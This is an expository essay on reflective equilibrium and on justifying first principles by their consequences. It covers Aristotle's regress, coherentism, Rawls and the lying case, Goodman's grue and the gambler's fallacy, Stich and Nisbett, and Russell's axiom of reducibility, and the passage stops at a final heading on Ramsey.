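# Reflective equilibrium in ethics and the justification of axioms by their consequences

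## What can count as a reason for a first principle

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's moral principles and particular moral judgments agree after the person has revised each in light of the other. The term also refers to the method of seeking that state. The American philosopher John Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the method now dominates moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Similarly, some mathematicians accept an axiom, a statement that a theory assumes without proof, partly because results they already believe follow from it.

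We expect a moral principle to support the judgments that fall under it, and an axiom to support its theorems. In reflective equilibrium and in the justification of axioms by their consequences, the support also runs the other way, which can seem backwards. Whether this is a mistake depends on what else could support a first principle, and there are few candidates.

### The regress of reasons

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. It gives us reason to believe the conclusion only if we already have some reason to believe the premises, and a proof of the premises would need premises of its own. The same problem arises outside mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates it with a student, Lucy, who believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are other beliefs, such as that she has done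 well before and has prepared, and those beliefs need reasons too. If she believes that she has done well before because she remembers her last mark, she also needs a reason to trust that memory.

She could stop there and hold that a clear memory deserves belief without further argument, a view philosophers call foundationalism. In its strictest form, the stopping points must be self-evident, so that anyone who understands them sees that they are true. She could instead go on giving reasons forever, though nobody has an infinite stock of them. Or she could let her beliefs support each other, which is called coherentism. The good mark fits with the weeks she spent studying the subject, those weeks fit with how easily she now answers old exam questions, and that ease fits with the good mark.

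Aristotle faced the same choice in the fourth century BC, and in *Posterior Analytics* he argued against two groups. Some held that nobody knows anything, because a chain of proofs either never ends or ends in something unproved. Others held that everything can be proved, because proofs can run in a circle. Aristotle agreed with the first group that no one can get through infinitely many steps, and he concluded that the chain must end in truths people know without proof.

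Aristotle argued against circular proof on the ground that a proof must start from something prior to its conclusion and better known, whereas in a circle the same statement would have to come both before and after itself. He also argued that a circular proof establishes only that if A is true then A is true, which he said is an easy way to prove anything. Suppose A implies B and B implies C, so that A implies C. In a circle the last statement is the same as the first, so C is A, and the conclusion that A implies C means only that A implies A.

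He was right about proof, since the statements in a ring of implications may all be false together. But a coherentist need not be offering a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laurence BonJour replied to the regress in 1985 by denying that reasons run in a line. On his view, a whole system of beliefs is justified by its coherence, and a single belief is justified only as a member of the system. A set of beliefs is coherent to the degree that it is consistent and its members support or predict one another. C. I. Lewis had offered a more exact definition in 1946, on which a set is coherent if each member is more probable given all the rest than it would be otherwise. Lucy's beliefs pass that test, but so do the statements in a well-plotted detective novel.

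Lewis also had an example that helps to show what coherence can add. Two witnesses who have not spoken to each other both report that John was at the scene of a robbery. Write A for the claim that he was there, and E1 and E2 for the two reports. If each report depends only on whether A is true, and not on the other report, then Bayes's theorem (the rule for revising a probability on new evidence) gives

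P(A | E1, E2) / P(not-A | E1, E2) = [P(A) / P(not-A)] × [P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not-A)] × [P(E2 | A) / P(E2 | not-A)]

Each report naming John multiplies the odds that he was there by how many times likelier the witness is to name him if he was there than if he was not. If the probability starts at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each of two witnesses is three times as likely to name John if he was there, one report raises the probability to 25 percent and both raise it to 50 percent. If each witness is equally likely to name John either way, the probability stays at 10 percent even when the reports agree. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that, on the standard assumptions, agreement can only strengthen support that the individual reports already provide. Michael Huemer, who published the first argument of this kind in 1997, later decided that its assumptions misdescribe what it is for witnesses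 to be independent, so the question is not fully settled.

### Two kinds of support for an axiom

The traditional answer to the regress in mathematics was Aristotle's view that the axioms are self-evident. The philosopher of mathematics Penelope Maddy, in *Believing the Axioms. I* (1988), considered that answer no longer tenable. Some assumptions that once looked self-evident turned out to be false. One of them comes from set theory, the theory of collections in which mathematicians can express most of their subject. It held that for every property, there is a set of all the things that have it. But a set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly if it were not, so there can be no such set. Set theorists also now debate candidate axioms that even their strongest supporters don't find obvious.

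Mathematicians give roughly two kinds of reasons for accepting an axiom. Intrinsic justification appeals to the axiom's own plausibility or to the concept it describes. Extrinsic justification appeals to its consequences, such as accepted results it implies or problems it solves. A toy example is the axiom that every whole number has a next one. The intrinsic case is that anyone who understands counting sees that one can always add one more. This appeals to intuition, meaning that the statement seems true to someone who has not inferred it from anything else. The extrinsic case is that without the axiom, some sums that everybody believes have answers would not have them. If the numbers stopped at 1,000, then 600 + 600 would have no answer.

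Maddy's real examples follow the same pattern. The axiom of infinity states that there is an infinite set, and Fraenkel, Bar-Hillel and Levy, in a textbook she quotes, defend it by what it makes possible. Arithmetic with whole numbers and fractions doesn't require infinite sets, but one cannot develop even the notion of a real number (the square root of 2, for instance) from finite sets alone, so anyone who wants calculus needs the axiom.

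Aristotle's objection to circular reasoning arises again here. *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, 2020) quotes a version of it from the philosopher Mary Tiles, who argues that if set theory is to provide the foundations for other mathematical propositions, it would be circular to support its axioms by appeal to those propositions. The logician Kurt Gödel gave a partial answer in a 1947 paper, forty years after Bertrand Russell first drew a similar distinction. Gödel was especially interested in consequences that mathematicians can prove without the new axiom, but whose proofs are much simpler and easier to find with it. These consequences can support the axiom because there is some independent reason to believe them, without which they would give it no support.

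The line between intrinsic and extrinsic support is less clear than the definitions suggest. Barton and colleagues doubt that it is sharp enough to be useful, and the history of set theory is good evidence for their view. Textbooks often present the axioms as following from the idea that sets form in stages, each set containing only things from earlier stages, but that idea emerged fully only after Ernst Zermelo and others had written the axioms down. Maddy makes a related point that an infinite stage now seems to be part of the intuitive picture, but would hardly seem so if Georg Cantor had not first taken the risk of assuming infinite sets and shown how much one could do with them. If this is right, the success of these assumptions has changed what set theorists find obvious, and their intuitions had already shifted somewhat before anyone cited them as evidence.

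### A rule against lying

In ethics the counterpart of an axiom is a principle, a general statement offered to account for many particular judgments. Rawls starts only from considered judgments, which people make when they are informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. These conditions favour judging well.

Take the principle that lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to the door and asks whether your friend is hiding in the house. You cannot avoid answering, and only a lie will save him. Most people judge that you should lie. They cannot keep both that judgment and the principle, so they must revise one or the other.

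One repair is to change the rule. The French writer Benjamin Constant did this in a passage that Kant quotes in his reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). Constant, writing the same year, held that one owes the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that "no man has a right to a truth that injures others". The murderer therefore has no claim to an honest answer. The other repair is to keep the rule and change the verdict, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Kant did this, holding that you must tell the murderer the truth. He argued that a lie wrongs mankind in general, even if it harms nobody in particular, because it undermines the trust on which all contracts rest. He added that a lie can misfire, since your friend may have slipped out unnoticed and the murderer, sent away by your lie, may run into him in the street.

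The point about misfiring is weak, since honesty can misfire too and you have every reason to expect that it will. The point about trust is more serious, but it has persuaded few readers. *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann 2025) reports that interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse", and that it has done more than anything else Kant wrote to scare students off his moral theory. These readers treat their verdict on one case as evidence against a general principle. Kant would not have allowed this, because he thought that reason establishes the duty of truthfulness independently of cases, and that a man who asks for time to consider possible exceptions is already a potential liar. Someone who follows Rawls's method could still reach Kant's verdict, but only after finding the principle more convincing, on reflection, than the judgment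 against it.

Suppose you amend the rule so that it permits any lie that saves a life. Then a man lies to a hospital about his brother's symptoms, the brother gets a transplant ahead of his turn, and the next patient on the list dies. Most people would condemn that lie, so the rule needs amending again. Constant's version handles this case better, because the hospital has a right to the truth. But someone then has to explain what gives a person a right to the truth, a phrase Kant complained was obscure. Rawls describes this going back and forth as working "from both ends". Even the firmest convictions are only provisional fixed points, and a new case can upset the balance later. Versions of the method differ in how much they consider. Narrow reflective equilibrium makes small corrections to a person's existing views, while wide reflective equilibrium compares those views with rival principles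 and with theories from other fields.

### One method for science, logic, mathematics and ethics

The lying case and the axioms are alike because they belong to a single line of thought. The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal traces it through mathematics, science, logic and ethics in *The emergence of justification in ethics* (2005). John Stuart Mill claimed in 1843 that mathematics rests ultimately on observation, and that it is so reliable partly because people test it every day in markets and in surveying. A century later W. V. Quine treated science, mathematics and logic as one body of belief that adjusts as a whole to experience. Nelson Goodman described rules of inference and particular inferences as correcting each other, and Rawls and Israel Scheffler carried the idea into ethics in the 1950s. Føllesdal openly defends the circle that Aristotle rejected. He humorously illustrates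 it with Baron von Münchhausen, who lifted himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair.

Føllesdal gives the method five features:

1. Coherence. Particular statements gain support by following from general ones, and general statements gain support when the particular statements people want do follow from them.
2. Total corrigibility. No statement is immune to revision, and this includes reports of observations.
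3. Different fields of application. The method can work in science, mathematics, logic and ethics, though philosophers disagree about whether evidence can pass from one field to another. Morton White thought that it could, and that a moral feeling might sometimes lead someone to revise a factual statement.
4. Pre-reflective, intuitive acceptance. Reflection strengthens some of the things a person already accepts and weakens others, but there is no separate source of evidence from which to build a new set of views.
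5. Perception and other sources of evidence. Some acceptances deserve more trust than others because of where they come from.

The fifth feature is the difficult one in ethics. Most philosophers give observation a special standing in science. Føllesdal finds it much less clear whether anything has that standing in ethics, and Rawls changed his mind about it. In 1951 he seemed to give particular moral judgments the role that observations play in science, but in later work he gave no class of judgments special standing.

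The purpose of the method is also in some doubt. Føllesdal reads Rawls's later writings, including *A Theory of Justice*, as offering only a practical way to reach agreement. That reading seems too modest for the book, in which Rawls writes that the justification of a conception of justice is a matter of "the mutual support of many considerations". Føllesdal wants justification as well as agreement, and he looks for it in the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Husserl held that every request for reasons eventually leads back to things people accept without ever having thought about them, and that there is nothing more ultimate to turn to. This may explain why the questions stop where they do, but it does not show that what people accept at that point is true. Føllesdal concedes that self-interest and culture often make what people accept about morality unreliable.

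If the arithmetic of the two witnesses is a fair guide, agreement between principles and judgments gives a reason to believe them only when the judgments have some credibility to begin with, and the reason is weaker when the judgments all come from the same source. A mathematician can often check a consequence of an axiom by a proof that does not use the axiom. It is harder to say what would provide a similar check on a judgment about lying, and one person's moral judgments may come largely from one upbringing.

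The other question is whether a machine could bring the agreement about. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach the ideal form of reflective equilibrium, because nobody can examine every possible principle and every argument for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the method in its pure form "impossibly demanding". A computer could make far more of the comparisons than a person can. Paul Thagard has already treated coherence as a computing problem, in which a program sorts claims into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many of the links and conflicts between them as possible. But in Rawls's method a principle has no influence until the person deliberating accepts it, so even if a program found the principles that best fit someone's judgments, that person would still have to decide whether to believe them.

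## Goodman on rules of inference and the gambler's fallacy

Rawls credited the idea of reflective equilibrium to Nelson Goodman, who had proposed it for rules of inference, not morals. Rules of inference are a good test of the method because we can often check independently whether a rule works.

Goodman set out his argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), while working on David Hume's problem of what justifies our predictions. Bread has nourished us in the past and we expect it to nourish us tomorrow, but we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's loaf will poison us. Goodman thought we should first decide what kind of justification we are asking for. It can't be a guarantee, since good predictions sometimes turn out false. He therefore looked at how we justify deductions, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and tried to justify predictions in the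 same way.

### Rules and inferences in deduction

Goodman argued that we justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows a valid general rule, and justify the rule by showing that it agrees with the deductions we actually make and accept. He admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous, writing that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". We amend a rule when it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

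Suppose someone proposes the rule that if some A are B and some B are C, then some A are C. The rule seems to work when we reason that some doctors are women, some women are tall, and so some doctors are tall. But it also lets us infer that some dogs are cats, because some dogs are pets and some pets are cats. We can prevent this by changing the second premise to "all B are C", since not all pets are cats.

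*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes a puzzle, studied by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, in which people make an inference they should give up. Each of four cards has a mask over either its left half or its right half. Card A shows a circle on the left, card B shows no circle on the left, card C shows a circle on the right, and card D shows no circle on the right. Which masks must you remove to find out whether every one of these cards with a circle on the left also has a circle on the right?

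The correct answer is A and D, but only 5 of 128 university students in one group gave it. The most common wrong answers were A and C, or A alone. People who leave out D seem to infer that a card without a circle on the right is irrelevant to the question. But they also accept that a single counterexample refutes a generalization, and D may be one. Few of us would give up that rule, so we have to give up the inference.

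People don't always give up an inference when they see that it is mistaken. Many who had chosen only A took the masks off A and D, found a circle under each, and agreed that D made the claim false, but still insisted that they had needed to see only A. People do much better when the claim is that any sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp, although the logic is the same. In one experiment, 22 of 24 people knew which envelopes to turn over. Someone who gets the envelopes right could use that answer to correct their answer about the cards, which is the kind of adjustment Goodman had in mind.

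Logicians argue in this way too. Martin (2024), in *Reflective equilibrium in logic*, gives the example of Sören Halldén's 1949 logic for vague words. If Jack is borderline bald, Halldén's logic does not allow one to infer from "Jack is not a philosopher" that "Jack is not a bald philosopher". Timothy Williamson counted this against the logic, because the inference is plainly good.

It is not always so clear what to revise. C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford showed in 1932 that two harmless-looking rules let you derive anything from a contradiction. The first rule is that P implies "P or Q", whatever Q may be. The second is that "P or Q" and "not P" together imply Q. Suppose it is raining and also not raining. Since it is raining, either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. Most logicians keep both rules and accept the result, while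 others drop one to avoid it. Goodman offers no advice on how to choose between these responses.

Michael Resnik, Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, and Georg Brun have since defended reflective equilibrium as an account of how we justify logic. Brun wants the judgments to be about whether an inference is valid, while Peregrin and Svoboda more often speak of whether it is correct. Martin prefers something like correctness, because "valid" is a technical term and most people whose reasoning logicians study have no opinion about validity.

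Martin also finds an ambiguity in Goodman. Goodman may have meant that the inferences people accept are our evidence about which rules are valid, or that a rule's validity is nothing more than its agreement with those inferences. A whole community can be wrong about a rule on the first reading, but it is hard to see how it could be on the second.

### Emeralds that are green and grue

Goodman treated predictions in the same way. A prediction is good if it follows the rules of induction, and those rules are good if they accurately describe the predictions we accept. An obvious candidate is the rule that when every A examined so far has been B, we should expect the next A to be B. Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show that this rule can't be right as it stands.

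A thing is "grue" if either someone has examined it before midnight tonight and it is green, or nobody has examined it before then and it is blue. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* sets out the problem with 1,000 emeralds that someone has already examined, all of them green and therefore also grue. If we apply the rule to "green", we should expect an emerald that a miner digs up tomorrow to be green. If we apply it to "grue", we should expect that emerald to be grue, which means blue, since nobody will have examined it before midnight. The same rule and evidence therefore lead to conflicting predictions, even though no stone has to change color.

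Examining more emeralds today won't help decide whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. On either hypothesis, the next one examined today is certain to be green, so by Bayes's theorem each new stone leaves the odds between the two unchanged. Someone who starts out thinking "all green" 99 times as probable as "all grue" will still think so after examining a million emeralds.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition does. The word "bleen" applies to blue things examined before midnight and to green things not examined before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before midnight, and otherwise bleen", and could make the same objection to "green".

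Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used "green" in many past predictions and have never used "grue". The success of those predictions can't alone favor "green", because anyone who had been predicting with "grue" all this time would have been right exactly as often. The difference is therefore in which word people have actually used. Goodman could readily accept this, since his standard had always been the predictions people accept, but it makes his solution depend entirely on those predictions being reasonable.

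### The gambler's rule

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, asked what rules people's predictions actually agree with. Their main example is a gambler who keeps losing on his favorite number at roulette and bets on it more stubbornly because he thinks it is due. He seems to be following the gambler's fallacy, the rule that in a fair game, the longer an outcome has failed to occur, the more likely it is to occur next time.

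A coin shows what is wrong with it. Six tosses of a fair coin can come out in 64 ways, all equally likely. Only two of them begin with five heads: five heads and then another head, and five heads and then a tail. So for someone who has just seen five heads,

P(tail next | five heads) = (1/64) / (2/64) = 1/2

The gambler is right that six heads in a row are rare, but five heads followed by a tail are exactly as rare, and the five heads have already happened by the time he bets. His mistake can cost him money. If he thinks the chance of a tail has risen to 70 percent, he will pay 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. The ticket is worth 50 cents, so he loses an average of 15 cents per ticket.

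Many people reason this way, and some endorse the rule on reflection. Henry Coppée was professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when his textbook *Elements of Logic* first came out. In the 1874 edition, he wrote that if one face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chances grow until they are close to certainty, and that "it must come." Coppée's rule agreed with his predictions, so by Goodman's standard both were justified.

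Stich and Nisbett add other cases. In one kind of experiment, people look at figures for a medical treatment:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

The treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate, 87.5 percent, yet many people conclude that the treatment works, pointing out that most of the treated patients got better. In another case, people estimate the average height of children whose parents are both at the 95th percentile for their sex. Most expect the children to be at about the 95th percentile too, but on average they will be shorter, because very tall parents usually owe some of their height to luck that they don't pass on. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

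The evidence that people make these inferences is much stronger than the evidence that they would accept the rules behind them, and Stich and Nisbett concede that part of their case rests on anecdote and conjecture. Still, Goodman's account is about what justification is, so even a single case like Coppée's is a problem for it.

### More reflection, or better reasoners

A defender of Goodman can say that Coppée had not reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett found that they could often talk people out of the fallacy by asking whether past throws of a die have any causal effect on future ones. People say no, and then can't explain how a number could become more likely because it hasn't come up for a long time.

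But Stich and Nisbett also tried arguing for the fallacy. They told a few people that a fair coin must produce roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so a streak of heads must lead to extra tails later. Some began to doubt their rejection of the fallacy, and the experimenters stopped there "for obvious moral reasons". They concluded that further reflection has no single outcome and that much depends on who guides it.

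Arithmetic shows why the argument about the long run is a bad one. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row and you toss it another 990 times, you should expect 495 heads and 495 tails from those later tosses. That makes 505 heads in 1,000 tosses, or 50.5 percent. After 10,000 tosses you should expect 5,005 heads, or 50.05 percent. The ten extra heads are still there, but they are a smaller share of the total. Someone who works through this can see which of the two lessons to trust. But the reason to trust it is the arithmetic, and a person can reach a comfortable agreement between rule and practice without ever doing it.

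The defender might instead accept the result and say that the rule is justified for Coppée but not for us. Stich and Nisbett find it bizarre to call the fallacy justified for a dice player in Las Vegas, and they report that nearly everyone they know of agrees. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that their objection is itself an appeal to intuition. The critics are testing a general account of justification against a judgment about a case, much as Goodman would. That seems fair, and they don't need the intuition here, because the dice player's losses are evidence against his rule regardless of anyone's intuitions.

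L. Jonathan Cohen gave a more ambitious reply in 1981, arguing that no experiment could show people to be fundamentally irrational. Stich reconstructs the argument as follows. To find out how people ought to reason, we look for the simplest theory that fits most of their intuitions about particular cases. To describe people's actual ability to reason, which Cohen calls their competence, a psychologist looks for the simplest theory that fits the same intuitions. The two theories must therefore be the same, so people's competence can't fall short of the standard. People do make mistakes, but these are failures of performance, caused by inattention or poor memory, like a fluent speaker's slips of the tongue.

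Coppée's passage is hard to see as a slip, because people who misspeak usually correct themselves when they hear what they have said, and Coppée left his mistake in a revised edition. Cohen has a better case with the people who dropped the fallacy as soon as someone asked them about causes, since they seem to have already had what they needed to reason correctly.

Stich objects that Cohen assumes everyone has the same reasoning competence. People might differ in how they reason, just as French and English speakers differ in their linguistic competence. If they do, Cohen's method produces several standards and gives no way of choosing among them. We need to choose because we have to decide whether the gambler is right, whereas we don't have to decide whether French or English is the correct language. We can't simply adopt the majority's standard, since most people seem to ignore regression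 to the mean, in which case, Stich concludes, "most infer badly".

Stich and Nisbett proposed that a rule of inference is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium for the experts. The gambler may think that his own reflection settles whether his rule is justified, but he could ask people who know more about inference than he does. The proposal gives the right answer in all of Stich and Nisbett's examples.

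They then found a problem with it. Someone can say, "I know that the experts reject this rule, but I have thought about it and they are wrong." This may be foolish, but it isn't a contradiction, as it would be if "justified" meant "in agreement with what the experts accept". So they settled on a looser account, in which someone who calls a rule justified is saying that it agrees with the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They accepted that some disputes about whom to trust would have no rational resolution, and that power, personal style and historical accident would decide them, as in politics. Stich, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, went further and argued that we cannot use reflective equilibrium to decide which of several ways of thinking to adopt.

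Trusting experts is usually sensible, but it doesn't explain what makes a rule a good one. A reader in 1874 looking for an expert on inference might well have found Professor Coppée. The reader would have done better to ask a mathematician, since mathematicians had known how to calculate the chances in dice games for two centuries. But the reason to prefer the mathematicians is that their calculations were correct, and someone who can follow the calculations can see that without asking who the experts are.

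### Bringing in probability theory

Goodman's version of the method is narrow, as Martin points out, because the only evidence it allows for a rule is judgments about particular inferences. Philosophers of logic now generally agree that this is too little evidence. In wide reflective equilibrium, the gambler also has to reconcile his rule with his background theories, and the relevant one here is probability theory.

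The gambler already believes that the coin is fair and that one toss has no effect on another. According to probability theory, the chance of a series of such tosses is the product of their separate chances, so five heads followed by a tail has a probability of (1/2)^6, or 1/64, and so does six heads. He can't believe all this and keep his rule. He could keep the rule by deciding that earlier tosses affect later ones, but he would then need to explain how.

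A background theory helps only if it has some support apart from the judgments it is used to test. Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium for ethics, made this a condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without it a person might only be counting the same judgments twice. Probability theory easily meets the condition, because its support comes from counting equally likely cases and from long records of actual throws, not from anyone's feeling that a number is due.

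Beisbart and Brun give this as their general answer to the objection that reflective equilibrium starts from unreliable intuitions. A person who relies on intuitions should also have a theory of when intuitions can be trusted, and should use it to discard the unreliable ones. The same goes for memory and perception. Those theories are themselves justified through further rounds of adjustment.

Richard Foley complained in 1993 that advice like this is nearly empty, since it amounts to considering whatever you think relevant and resolving conflicts however you think best. Beisbart and Brun reply that a general theory of justification needn't specify which sources are reliable, just as a theory on which reliable methods justify beliefs needn't list those methods. This is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the person reflecting. A gambler who believes in lucky numbers, for example,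 also has background theories, and he may find that they fit his bets very well.

People can also keep a belief after losing their reasons for it. In an experiment that Stich describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them that they were doing well, badly or about average. The experimenters later explained that they had made the scores up, and showed people the instruction sheet that had assigned them to a group. Those told they were doing well still rated their own ability higher than the average group did, and those told they were doing badly rated it lower.

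Agreement between rule and practice is therefore not enough to justify either when the practice is bad. Coppée's rule and predictions supported each other and both were wrong, as a slaveholder's principles and moral judgments might be. Bringing in further considerations helps if they are more reliable than the ones already there.

### Judging rules by what they achieve

Paul Thagard prefers to compare rules by their results. In *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, Thagard (2009) shares the worry that reflective equilibrium is fragile and unreliable, and he rejects the view of some readers that his work on coherence makes him a supporter of the method. Decades earlier, in *From the Descriptive to the Normative in Psychology and Logic*, he had argued that even wide reflective equilibrium is not an adequate model for revising logical principles in the light of psychology.

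His alternative has five steps:

1. Pick out a domain of practices.
2. List the candidate norms for it.
3. Identify the goals of the practices.
4. Find out how well each practice achieves the goals.
5. Adopt the practices that do best.

He illustrates it with patients who have chest pain from blocked arteries. Doctors might operate, insert a stent, prescribe drugs or wait and see. The goals include a longer life, a better quality of life and perhaps lower costs. Doctors can use clinical trials to find out which treatment best serves these goals.

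The gambler's rule does badly on this test. His goal is to predict the next toss and make money. If he writes down what follows each run of five heads, he will find that tails comes up about half the time. He can learn this without consulting his intuitions about the rule or finding an expert.

The procedure is harder to apply to induction as a whole, because the goals of induction conflict. Thagard's three goals are reliability, understanding and practical importance. If you confirmed that everything in your study weighs less than 100 kilograms, your conclusion would be reliable but useless. Scientists who infer hidden causes are often wrong, as they were about phlogiston and the aether, but the same kind of inference led them to electrons and viruses. Thagard thinks this kind of inference is worth the errors. Someone who cared more about avoiding error might disagree, and the procedure's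 five steps include no rule for weighing one goal against another.

They don't help much with grue either. Up to now, predictions with "grue" would have been exactly as reliable as predictions with "green", so comparing their records gives us no reason to prefer either. We might prefer "green" for the sake of understanding, since nobody can explain why a stone's color should depend on when someone first looked at it. But that is a judgment about what makes a good explanation, and we would have to justify it too.

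## Russell's axiom of reducibility and support from consequences

No experiment can test an axiom of logic, but Bertrand Russell proposed testing such axioms against arithmetic. In trying to derive mathematics from logic, he and Alfred North Whitehead found that they needed premises much less obvious than the mathematics itself. They openly accepted the most notorious of these, the axiom of reducibility, largely for its results.

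### The order of proof and the order of belief

Russell explained the idea in a 1907 lecture to the Cambridge Mathematical Club, which Patton (2017), in *Russell's Method of Analysis and the Axioms of Mathematics*, quotes at length. A derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 from logic goes through many obscure statements, and we are more certain of the conclusion than of the premises. The derivation would therefore be a silly way to convince anyone that 2 + 2 = 4. Russell replied that it instead proves that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from those premises, which gives us a reason to believe them.

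In most of mathematics, we believe a theorem because it follows from premises we already believe. For example, we believe that there are infinitely many primes because Euclid deduced it from simpler facts. Russell argued that near the foundations of mathematics, we tend instead to believe the premises because we can see that their consequences are true. He called this method "regressive" because it works backward from results to premises, and he thought it was essentially the method of science. Physicists deduce the behavior of radio waves from Maxwell's equations, but they believe the equations because experiments agree with their consequences.

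Working backward can also reveal assumptions that people made without noticing. In the summer of 1904, Russell was checking Whitehead's proof of what they called the multiplicative axiom and found that an earlier step implicitly relied on it. The multiplicative axiom is a form of the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way of choosing one member from each.

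Russell thought that deriving a theorem from an axiom makes both a little more certain. But Mayo-Wilson points out in *Russell on Logicism and Coherence* that Russell did not think coherence could do this alone. Some of the statements must already be credible, as in the example of the two witnesses to the robbery. Russell compared knowledge to a bridge on many piers, each of which holds up the road and also steadies the others through the girders between them.

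### What the theory of types broke

Russell developed his theory of types in response to the paradox of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The theory sorts things into levels, with individuals such as people and chairs at the bottom, properties of individuals above them, then properties of those properties, and so on. It reinterprets statements about sets as statements about properties. A property can apply only to things on a lower level, so it makes no sense to ask whether a set is a member of itself, and the paradox can't arise.

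Klement (2019) explains in *Russell's Logicism* that Russell went further because he also wanted to block paradoxes about language. One is "I am lying", and another is about the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables, which that phrase names in eighteen. Russell thought that all these paradoxes involve a vicious circle, in which someone defines a thing by referring to a collection that includes it. He therefore divided the properties on each level into orders. Being brave is a property of the lowest order. The definition of having all the qualities of a great general refers to a collection of properties, so Russell put this property in a higher order, outside that collection.

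But mathematicians routinely use definitions of this kind. Russell defined a natural number as anything that has every property that belongs to 0 and passes from each number to the next. This definition justifies proof by induction: if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every natural number has it. But once properties come in orders, "every property" can only mean every property of some particular order. To prove that the sum of two natural numbers is a natural number, we would normally fix a number m and use induction on the property "m + x is a natural number". The definition of "natural number" refers to all properties of some order, so this property belongs to a higher order, and the induction doesn't cover it.

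Calculus has the same problem. We can treat a real number as the set of all fractions below it. If a set of real numbers has an upper bound, its least upper bound should be the set of fractions that lie below at least one of those numbers. But this definition refers to a collection of real numbers, so the bound it defines belongs to a higher order than those numbers. Many textbook proofs need least upper bounds, including the usual proof that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero.

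The axiom of reducibility repairs the damage. According to the axiom, for every property φ, of whatever order, there is a property f of the lowest order that applies to exactly the same things:

(∃f)(∀x)(φx ↔ f!x)

The exclamation mark shows that f is of the lowest order. In the example about sums, the axiom supplies a lowest-order property that belongs to exactly those x for which m + x is a natural number. We can use induction on that property instead, and the theorem follows.

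### Why the axiom was hard to believe

The axiom is easy to believe about a finite collection. In *Principia Mathematica*, whose first volume came out in 1910, Whitehead and Russell used the example of great generals. There have been only finitely many, and each was born at some exact instant. "Born at this instant, or at that one", and so on to the end of the list, is a property of the lowest order that all great generals have and nobody else does. For an infinite collection the list would never end, so this argument fails where mathematicians most need the axiom.

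The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how the axiom could be false. It would fail in a world with infinitely many basic qualities where, for each quality, somebody matches a woman named Anna in every respect except that one. Matching Anna completely means having every basic quality she has and lacking every one she lacks. A lowest-order property can mention only finitely many qualities, so somebody always matches Anna in all the qualities it mentions but differs from her in another. That person has the lowest-order property if Anna does, but does not match her completely, so no lowest-order property picks out exactly the people who do. Whether our world is like this seems to be a question of fact, which Ramsey (1925), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, considered reason enough to keep the axiom out of mathematics.

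Whitehead and Russell agreed that the axiom of reducibility was not self-evident, but they thought self-evidence is never more than part of the reason for accepting an axiom. They gave three reasons for accepting one: many nearly certain statements follow from it, nobody knows an equally plausible way for those statements to be true if it is false, and nothing that is probably false follows from it. They considered the evidence for reducibility very strong by this standard.

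A calculation shows how much depends on there being no equally plausible alternative. Write A for the axiom and T for the results that follow from it. By Bayes's theorem,

P(A | T) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(not-A) × P(T | not-A)]

Suppose we first give the axiom a probability of 20 percent. If the results would have only a 5 percent chance of being true if the axiom were false, they raise its probability to 83 percent. If they would have a 90 percent chance, they raise it only to 22 percent. It is odd to talk about the chance that ordinary arithmetic is true, but the example shows that even results we are certain of hardly support an axiom if they would probably be true without it.

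Critics mostly doubted that the axiom's consequences were enough to justify it. Wahl (2011) reports in *The Axiom of Reducibility* that philosophers have generally condemned the axiom as ad hoc, added only because the theory would not otherwise yield the required theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Principia Mathematica* quotes Akihiro Kanamori's complaint that Russell built a complex system of orders and types "only to collapse it" with this axiom.

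Russell too was unhappy with the axiom of reducibility, and in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) he called it a blot on the system. He had compared it to Euclid's parallel axiom, long considered a blot on geometry, and had expected that someone would eventually find a way to do without reducibility. He tried to do this himself for the second edition of *Principia* and believed he had recovered induction without the axiom, but Kurt Gödel found a mistake in the proof in 1944.

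### Ramsey's simpler theory

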